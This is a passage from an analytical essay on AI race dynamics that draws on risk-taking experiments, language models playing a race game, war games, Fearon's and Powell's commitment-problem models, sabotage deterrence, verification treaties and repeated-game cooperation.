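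Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two higher levels of risk, the comparison they had registered in advance. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. Players in the 10 percent condition, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often in simple comparisons but not in the regressions.

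Attitudes to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, and those who picked riskier ones were no more likely to choose Unsafe. A choice between gambles worth at most £1.40 may not measure the attitude that matters in a race, but the result is a reason to doubt that recklessness alone explains racing.

Players responded more clearly to each other. In a regression that accounted for race position and each player's first move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In another regression, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks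 anyway.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is exploratory and weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

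The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would ruin everyone. A player who lost the race kept a few points and could not suffer a setback, so at high risk it could be safer to lose. A careful AI developer could still be ruined by a rival's catastrophe, so it would have less reason to be careful than the players had. But its own recklessness would also endanger other people, which might make it more careful. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

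### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

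Some models responded to the level of risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy when payoffs are calculated over whole races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level.

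The models were also very sensitive to instructions. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such an instruction is quite different from a person's own attitude to risk, so the contrast with the human results doesn't mean that models have stronger risk preferences.

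The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended partly on which letter meant safe. The language-model results are therefore poor evidence about what informed people or governments would do.

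### War games

War games use people with relevant experience and give them far more than two choices. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of AI companies and governments over several years of imagined AI development. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 of these games and describes races that made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

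In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior US officials responding to a crisis involving advanced AI. The exercises are more useful for studying how a government might handle such a crisis than whether it would have raced, because the scenario already settles much of the second question.

These exercises are more realistic than the experiments but provide weaker evidence. The designers decide how dangerous AI is, how much a lead is worth and what players can verify, and these determine whether racing makes sense. If players usually race under one set of rules, this may show only that the rules reward racing. Facilitators also judge the results of many moves, and the players risk neither money nor their careers. Someone playing a defence minister may also have a mistaken idea of what a real one would do.

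These games also usually lack a comparison group. To find out how knowing the risk changes behavior, researchers would need to run the same game many times and tell only some groups the true chance of catastrophe.

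## Promises that cannot be kept when power is shifting

International agreements, like those in the Intelligence Rising war games, can fail even when nobody is mistaken. Both sides may prefer an agreement to a conflict, yet one can foresee that the other will later have reason to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why well-informed states go to war.

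### Why informed states fight

War destroys value, so two states could both do better by agreeing on a settlement in advance. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing \$100. If they fight, each pays \$20 and has an even chance of winning the whole amount, so each expects \$30. Any split that gives each more than \$30 is better for both than war. It is therefore puzzling that states ever fail to agree on one.

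One explanation is private information. If each state is sure it would win, each expects \$80 from fighting, and no split of \$100 can satisfy both. Rational states could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know. But a state that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight, so the other has reason not to believe it.

Commitment problems can cause war even when both states have complete information. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. Each state then expects \$60 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a war without a surprise attack, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. In July 1914, European leaders believed that striking first was a great advantage, yet they had been at peace with the same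 weapons.

He thinks shifts in power matter more. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Before the First World War, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was strong. Austria and Germany therefore had reason to distrust Russia even if they understood its motives correctly.

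### A two-period example

Suppose A and B have 1 unit to divide in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A would win a war now with a probability of 0.7, at a cost of 0.2, so it expects $0.7 \times 2 - 0.2 = 1.2$ from attacking. In the next period B will be stronger. A's chance of winning will be only 0.2 and its cost 0.1, so it could expect only $0.2 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.1$ from a war. B will then offer A 0.1, and A will have to accept.

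To prevent an attack now, B must make peace worth at least 1.2 to A. Even if B gives up the whole unit this period, peace is worth only $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$ to A, so A attacks.

A binding promise would leave both better off. If B could guarantee A 0.65 in each period, A would get 1.3 and B 0.7, while a war leaves B with 0.6 minus its own costs. But A correctly predicts that in the second period B would rather give it 0.1 than 0.65, and that it could do nothing about this, so A attacks.

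The result depends partly on who makes the offers. Suppose A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the second period, and B would also lose 0.1 from a war in that period. B would expect $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ from fighting, so A could keep 0.3. Peace would be worth up to 1.3 to A, so A would have no need to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a condition under which even the best possible terms are not enough. The rising state can give up everything now, but it can't credibly promise to accept less later than it could get by fighting. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be what each side could secure by fighting now, and $M_B'$ what B could secure by fighting next period. $T$ is the total value to be divided from now on, and $\delta$ is the weight the states give to the next period. They fight if

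$$\delta M_B' - M_B > T - (M_A + M_B).$$

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is the value a war now would waste. War follows if B's power grows by more in one period than the two rivals could save by not fighting.

In the example, let $\delta$ be 1 and let a war now cost B 0.2. B could then secure 0.4 now and 0.7 next period. B's power grows by 0.3, while a war would waste 0.4, so peace is possible if A gets good enough terms. If A's chance of winning next period were only 0.05, B could secure 0.85. B's power would grow by 0.45, so A would attack however the two bargained.

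A more destructive war makes a preventive attack less attractive. In another version of Powell's model, very patient states divide a fixed amount in every period, forever. If war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy at least half, no fall is large enough to make it attack.

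More information can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, as Powell recounts, Britain was unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went and made larger and larger concessions. By the time war came, it was more confident that he wanted more than it would concede.

Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where one side uses costly force to secure a share while it still can. Developers can race for the same reason. Developer A could offer to pay developer B to pause, but if A pays in advance, B can take the money and race anyway, and if A promises to pay after winning, it may no longer have any reason to pay by then. A developer that expects the other to break its promise may prefer to race for a chance of winning, despite the danger.

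### How far AI would shift power

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that private information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and it puts more weight on commitment problems. The argument holds only if superintelligence would shift power enormously and quickly.

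Fearon himself doubts that it would. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear rival. A successful first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. Even perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that arrive by other means.

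His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is still very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. If a much richer and better-armed country can't safely conquer North Korea, AGI would not necessarily let one great power conquer another. Fearon does not use his 1995 model in the essay, but in that model's terms, he is arguing that the shift in power would be smaller than many people fear. That would weaken the case for racing or attacking to avoid domination. The argument is less relevant to a state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems acting on their own.

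A state might also attack because it wrongly believes a huge shift is coming. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. But he points out that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them.

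Uncertainty about future power can help keep the peace. Models of commitment problems usually assume that states foresee power shifts. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes they estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and finds that the usual models predict too much war. Suppose A, in the two-period example, thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to stay at 0.7 or fall to 0.2. It then expects 0.35 in the second period instead of 0.1, and B can prevent war by giving up enough now. If A learns that the fall is certain, it attacks. Accurate forecasts of who will win an AI race could therefore make conflict more likely, even if accurate estimates of the danger make a pause more attractive.

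### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the fear of a rival's superintelligence could itself hold states back. They describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state can sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance. Because each state knows this, none starts such a project. They say this form of deterrence may soon exist between major powers, as it did with nuclear weapons, but that they are not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

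*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible default in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. States could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, and the Allies sabotaged Germany's during the Second World War. A state might make such threats because it fears domination or because it fears a rival's misaligned AI. The regime is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

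*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, and that the risk of war depends on how well its rival can see them. If the rival can see an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to complete it before the rival finds out. The rival, expecting this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

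In the two-period example, suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 unless B builds a new weapon. If B builds nothing, it can keep the peace by giving A 0.6 in each period, which leaves B with 0.8 in total. If B builds openly, A attacks before the weapon is ready and B gets at most 0.6, so B doesn't build.

If B can build in secret, it keeps 0.4 now and 0.9 next period, for a total of 1.3. A knows that B has this incentive. Suppose B gives A 0.7 this period to reassure it. Peace is then worth 1.3 to A if B is not building and 0.8 if it is, compared with 1.2 from attacking. A attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B is building, so it may attack even when B has built nothing.

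Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the Iraq war, which they argue began because the United States could not be sure about Iraq's weapons programmes. Spaniel replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began.

Even if states can see each other's AI projects, deterrence by sabotage may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such deterrence would slow both sides, whereas racing speeds both up. But better surveillance and security could make AI projects hard to sabotage covertly. States could then deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

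A leader may also struggle to deter sabotage of its project. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for greater damage to the leader's, much as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader's threat to retaliate in kind would then do little to deter an attack. Retaliation is also difficult if the victim doesn't know who attacked it. Cheap and deniable sabotage therefore makes a threat to sabotage a dangerous project more believable, but it also makes attacks more tempting when no such project exists.

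### What verification could achieve

A state that fears a hidden project needs evidence that its rival has stopped. The most detailed recent proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would limit AI training by the number of calculations used:

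| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ calculations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |

By the draft's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

Scher and colleagues think states could verify these limits because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might later reduce the need for inspections.

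Limits on chips would become less effective as researchers found ways to train better models with fewer calculations. The draft therefore also bans some research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. The research ban would probably be much harder to verify than the chip limits, because a few researchers are easier to hide than a large data centre.

Inspectors could also learn too much. According to Kreps and colleagues, who edited the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter that AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that thorough inspections would expose both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on ways to distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones, such as using different hardware. Companies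 might join for access to government contracts and markets. The distinction could make inspections less intrusive, but it would not stop a company from developing a dangerous civilian system.

Verification helps with hidden projects because it supplies missing information, but it doesn't solve the original two-period example, in which A already knows everything about B and its plans. Even in an agreement to pause, inspectors must discover cheating while the other side can still respond, before a superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The other remedies all require someone to change what the parties can do or what they gain from keeping their word.

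### Making promises worth keeping

An outside enforcer could punish B for breaking its promise. Companies in the same country already have such an enforcer in their government, which can make and enforce a law that limits all of them. Two rival developers could therefore solve a commitment problem that two rival states could not, if their government wanted to help and foreign developers did not take advantage of the limits.

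The United States and China have no government above them to enforce an agreement between them. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the two would initially make up the governing council. Together they could use sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls to press other countries to comply, and could disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. But if one of the two broke the agreement, the other would have to enforce it, perhaps by threatening the kind of sabotage Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

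Sharing the gains works better if the rising state transfers something now. A promise of future profits is no use if the state making it will later be strong enough to ignore it. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength. In the two-period example, B can give A enough to prevent war if A's chance of winning next period is at least 0.3. Suppose B hands over enough resources to raise that chance to 0.4. A could then secure 0.3 next period, so B needs to give A only 0.9 now. B ends up with 0.8, more than it would get from a war.

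In an AI race, a leader might share its chips or its most capable models with a rival. The concession would be credible because both would be hard to take back, but the rival could use its stronger position to demand more. Powell includes this among the commitment problems that can lead to war, and gives Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as an example of territory whose loss would affect later bargaining. Sharing dangerous models would also give more people access to them, so a transfer that reduces the risk of war could increase the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join an agreement access to AI for permitted uses, which would carry less of that risk but might do less to balance power.

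Slowing the shift avoids that trade-off. If B's rise takes longer, B has more chances to make concessions, and A loses less by waiting. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because the long period of uncertainty before AGI makes miscalculation more likely. That might help if the main danger is private information, but greater speed makes a commitment problem worse because it leaves less time to compensate the side that is falling behind.

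A pause that only postpones the same sudden shift does not remove A's reason to attack. Just before the pause ended, attacking would still be worth 1.2 to A, and peace at most 1.1. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, they estimate that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An agreement would therefore have to bind other countries during the pause. It would also have to settle who may build superintelligence afterwards and how the others could be sure of a share.

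## Cooperation when the last stage may decide everything

Two rivals can keep an agreement even with no government to enforce it if each will need the other's restraint again. AI developers build one generation of models after another, so if one developer breaks a pause now, its rivals may refuse to pause in the next generation. The developer has less reason to fear this if everyone knows which generation will be the last, or if winning one generation decides the contest permanently.

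### The threat of racing later

Suppose A and B play the example race game once for each generation of models, with both risks at 0.1, so that each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Both follow the rule of pausing until someone races, and racing in every round after that. A developer that breaks the pause gets 90 instead of 60, a gain of 30, but then gets 54 instead of 60 in every later round. It therefore does better to keep pausing if it expects at least five more rounds. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, and developers care about later rounds as much as the current one, the condition is

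$$\delta \ge \frac{90-60}{90-54} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

This assumes that the developers lose only that round's payoff in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe also ended the game, racing would put every later round at risk, and a chance of about 0.62 would be enough.

Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the developers still need some trust. If A thinks B is equally likely to follow the rule or to race throughout, pausing makes sense for A only if it expects at least 11 more rounds, which requires the chance of another round to be at least about 0.92.

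### Unravelling from the end

Now suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. In the ninth, each knows that the other will race in the tenth whatever happens, so pausing earns no reward and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every round before it, so they race from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction.

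If a catastrophe would end the game, cooperation may not unravel all the way back to the first round. With all the risks still at 0.1, a joint pause would be an equilibrium in the first two of the ten rounds, because the developers would have at least eight more rounds to lose.

Cooperation also depends on the nature of the last round. In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), Benoit and Krishna proved that if a game has more than one equilibrium, then under weak conditions, repeating it long enough with a known end can support almost any average payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), they extend the idea to ordinary rounds followed by a different kind of game, the "end-game". If the end-game has several equilibria, players can reward earlier restraint with a good one and punish cheating with a bad one.

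For example, suppose the risk is 0.1 in each of the first nine rounds and 0.6 in the tenth, which makes the tenth round an assurance game. Both developers plan to pause in the tenth round if nobody has raced before, and to race otherwise. Cheating in the ninth round gains 30, but it turns a joint pause worth 60 into a joint race worth 24, a loss of 36. Cheating earlier loses more, because the developers then also race in the rounds in between. The table shows what happens at other levels of final risk, again assuming that a catastrophe wipes out only that round's payoff.

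| Risk in the last round | Type of last round | Loss if both race there instead of pausing | What the developers can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 6, but they race anyway | Racing throughout |
| 0.45 | Assurance game | 27 | A joint pause in the last round only |
| 0.6 | Assurance game | 36 | A joint pause throughout |
| 0.5 with one racer, 0.9 with two | Pausing is dominant | 54, but neither would race | Racing until the last round, then a joint pause |

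At a final risk of 0.5, the threat of racing in the final round exactly balances the temptation to race earlier. Shared knowledge of a high risk can therefore matter most when that risk falls in the final round, because it may also hold developers back in earlier, safer rounds. But in the last row, the final round is so dangerous that nobody would race in it, so there is no threat to deter earlier racing.

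The threat may also be hard to believe. If B cheats in the ninth round, A can punish B in the tenth only by joining a race that leaves both with 24. Both would do better to pause anyway. If each expects the other to forgive, the threat deters neither. A greater known danger makes the punishment worse, but it also gives the victim more reason not to carry it out.

### Doubt about the rival

People often cooperate for a while even when every round is a prisoner's dilemma and everyone knows when the game will end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this by supposing that one player, B, thinks there is a small chance that the other, A, always plays tit-for-tat, pausing first and then copying B's previous move. A self-interested A would then want to act like a tit-for-tat player, because if A raced first, B would know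 that A wasn't one, and both would race from then on. B would also want to keep A cooperating for as long as possible. Both can therefore pause until near the end.

In this model, the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. The limit can be very large. In the example race game with risks of 0.1, if B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees restraint only while more than 363 rounds remain, and only in equilibria where no other equilibrium would be better for both players. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so a much shorter game might be enough for restraint, but the proof doesn't guarantee it in a race with ten generations of models.

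Knowing the rival better could remove the doubt that makes restraint possible. Restraint can survive even if A is self-interested, B knows it, and A knows that B knows, as long as B isn't sure that A knows that B knows. A keeps pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and B keeps pretending to believe it. If A's selfishness became common knowledge, both would race. In an assurance game, by contrast, common knowledge that both prefer a joint pause can help them pause together.

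The kind of doubt also matters. Suppose developers A and B are each unsure whether the other would rather pause together than race alone, perhaps because it takes the danger more seriously. This mutual doubt can support a long pause, though racing from the start remains an equilibrium. If everyone knows that A would rather race alone, doubt about B's preferences doesn't help, and both race throughout.

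### Experiments with a known last round

Early experiments gave seemingly conflicting evidence on whether people learn to reason backwards. In ten-round games that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986, players first defected in earlier rounds as they gained experience. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. Their players first defected in later rounds as they gained experience.

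Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reconciled these results by reanalysing data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and running a new one. Subjects first learn to cooperate until some chosen round and defect after that, which reduces early defections. Once they play this way, they gradually start defecting in earlier rounds, as backward induction would suggest.

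The new experiment varied the payoffs and the number of rounds. In each version, cooperating conditionally earns at least as much on average as always defecting only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate conditionally too. The second column gives the minimum probability needed, which predicted first-round cooperation well.

| Version | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in the first round |
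|---|---|---|
| Harsh payoffs, 4 rounds | 85% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| Harsh payoffs, 8 rounds | about 40% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Mild payoffs, 4 rounds | about 40% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Mild payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The two middle versions produced similar cooperation, although one was twice as long. Longer games therefore seem to increase cooperation mainly because they make it more valuable, not because people find it hard to reason back from a distant end. Among players who first defected late in the most cooperative version, the most common round for doing so moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games, first-round cooperation in that version stayed above 80 percent, while in the others it soon fell below 10 percent.

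A month-long experiment suggests that unravelling can stop. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games with changing partners over 20 weekdays. Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, and then the timing settled. Roughly 40 percent kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this cost them money. The others learned that such people were common and waited until about the eighth round to exploit them. In a simulation, cooperation survived as long as more than about a tenth of players were this persistent.

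Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent, which is impressive if every round counts equally. But only 15 to 20 percent of games ended without a defection, and most defections came in the last few rounds. If the last round of an AI race decided everything, the same players would usually fail to cooperate in that round.

The payoffs in the example race game are also much harsher. Over ten rounds with risks of 0.1, a developer would need a 60 percent chance that its rival is cooperative, compared with 11 percent in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. But AI developers will not replay their race hundreds of times, so they have less opportunity to learn to defect early.

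### Experiments without a known last round

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó separates the effect of not knowing when a game will end from the effect of playing a longer one. Some subjects played a fixed number of rounds, while others played games of the same average length in which whether there was another round depended on a dice roll. Subjects who didn't know which round would be the last cooperated more from the first round on. Cooperation was 9 percent in single-round games and 38 percent when there was always a three in four chance of another round. In the last round of fixed-length games, it was about as low as in single-round games.

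*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. The table gives its estimates of first-round cooperation for one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

The chance of another round had little effect on cooperation at first but a large one once subjects had experience. Cooperation was high only when it remained a good choice despite considerable doubt that the other player would cooperate, so developers that only just meet the 0.83 threshold may still race. The payoffs behind these estimates also favor cooperation more than those in the example race game. The gain from defecting against a cooperator is half the gain from joint cooperation over joint defection, compared with five times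 that gain in the example.

Late defection doesn't seem to come from misjudging the other player. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects what they expected their partners to do, and these expectations were generally accurate whether or not the game had a known end.

### Does AI development have a last stage?

Repeated interaction restrains a developer only if its rivals will still be able to respond. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think rivals will lose that ability after some generation of AI. Self-improving AI could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a developer that is six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. The leader might use that brief advantage to stop everyone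 else from catching up.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge spreads too easily. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but rivals could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

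Some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. They think research ideas in AI spread much more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

They treat self-improving AI as one possible exception but doubt that it would give anyone a lasting lead. In current systems, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the resources by about the same factor, so returns diminish. Shortages of chips, industrial capacity or electricity could also slow self-improvement, and a rival might have more of some of these. In 2024, for example, China added several times as much generating capacity as the United States did. If progress slowed, rivals would catch up once their own systems began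 to improve themselves.

This is only indirect evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development. The relation between resources and performance describes a given way of building models, but automated researchers would look for better ways. The examples of rapid copying mostly involve products that anyone could use, whereas a company could keep a self-improving system to itself. Rivals might still steal the system, but that would depend on the company's security rather than on how quickly published ideas spread.

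Catching up later also doesn't help a state that the leader has already disabled. Arbel and Tokson accept that a country could win permanently by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Like Fearon, they doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but consider it reckless to deploy before anyone can align it. Whether there is a last stage therefore depends on what a leader could do with its lead, as well as on how long the lead lasts. A catastrophe would be a last stage whoever was ahead.

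### An uncertain end date

If developers can't tell which generation will be decisive, they may behave as if the game had no known end. If each round of the example race game, with risks of 0.1, has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the developers expect nine more rounds, and the threat of later racing can sustain a pause. At 20 percent, they expect four more, which is too few for the threat to work. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves a related result for games that are certain to end. Cooperation can become possible when the number of rounds falls even slightly short of being common knowledge.

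Uncertainty about which round is the last may not sustain cooperation if everyone expects the end to become more likely. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and gradually falls towards a half. Joint cooperation gives each player 2, joint defection gives each 0, and a player who defects alone gets 5. The players defect from the beginning, even though they never know which round is the last. If defecting alone gives 4 instead, they can cooperate throughout, provided the chance of another round falls slowly enough. In the example race game, a pause would unravel if both developers expected that chance to fall to 0.8 and stay there.

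Better forecasts of when AI will become decisive could therefore undermine restraint, even though better estimates of its danger support it. The date matters less if the last round is an assurance game with a high enough risk, because the threat of a joint race in that round remains no matter how many rounds come before it. Larger stakes in the last round also support restraint. If the risk in that round is 0.6 and every payoff is ten times as large, the threat is worth 360, compared with a temptation of 30.

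That threat fails if cheating earlier lets a developer enter the last stage with a lead its rival can't overcome. The stage before the last then becomes decisive, and each developer may want to race before the other does, as in Tan's model of deployment. To prevent this, rivals must be able to respond before the lead becomes decisive.

In the laboratory, people cooperate much more when they can respond to each other quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, during which either player could change their action at any moment. Typically, both players cooperated about 90 percent of the time, even though they knew when the game would end. When they could change only eight times, cooperation was less than half as common, and when they chose just once, it was close to zero. Similarly, a developer would gain little by cheating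 if a rival could match its acceleration within days, unless a few days of self-improvement were enough to win.

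## How much of an arms race is misperception

A developer or state benefits from responding quickly to a rival only if it judges the rival correctly. A state that builds up its forces may be planning an attack or may fear one, and its rival often can't tell which. If both are only afraid, they are racing because each misjudges the other, which better knowledge might correct.

### Fear and greed look alike

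Many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off German trade.

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two explanations of how such situations get worse. In the spiral model, both states want only safety. Each thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive, so it takes the other's reaction as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, one state is aggressive and mistakes the other's restraint for weakness. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models attribute war to misperception, but to opposite misperceptions. The models also imply opposite policies. Reassurance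 can stop a spiral but invites an aggressor to take more, while firmness can deter an aggressor but frightens a state that was only defending itself.

Jervis gives an example of each mistake. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the treaty creating NATO threatened only countries planning aggression, and that any country claiming otherwise was showing its guilt. This reasoning ruled out the possibility that Soviet leaders were afraid. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had started.

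A state can seldom tell a rival's motives from its behaviour. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) notes that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If behaviour alone revealed motives, states would recognise a spiral of mutual fear and try to escape it. Jervis thinks hardly anything could have reassured Stalin, but that from the mid-1960s both sides built nuclear weapons mainly because they feared falling behind.

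A state can also race because it never considers that both sides might hold back. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis observes that the army never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A developer that left a joint pause out of its calculations would likewise race even in an assurance game.

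### When defence looks like attack

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell weapons meant for defence from weapons meant for attack.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | States threaten each other, but all may be able to feel safe |
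| They look different | Peaceful states can show their aims by how they arm, but aggression may still pay | Doubly stable |

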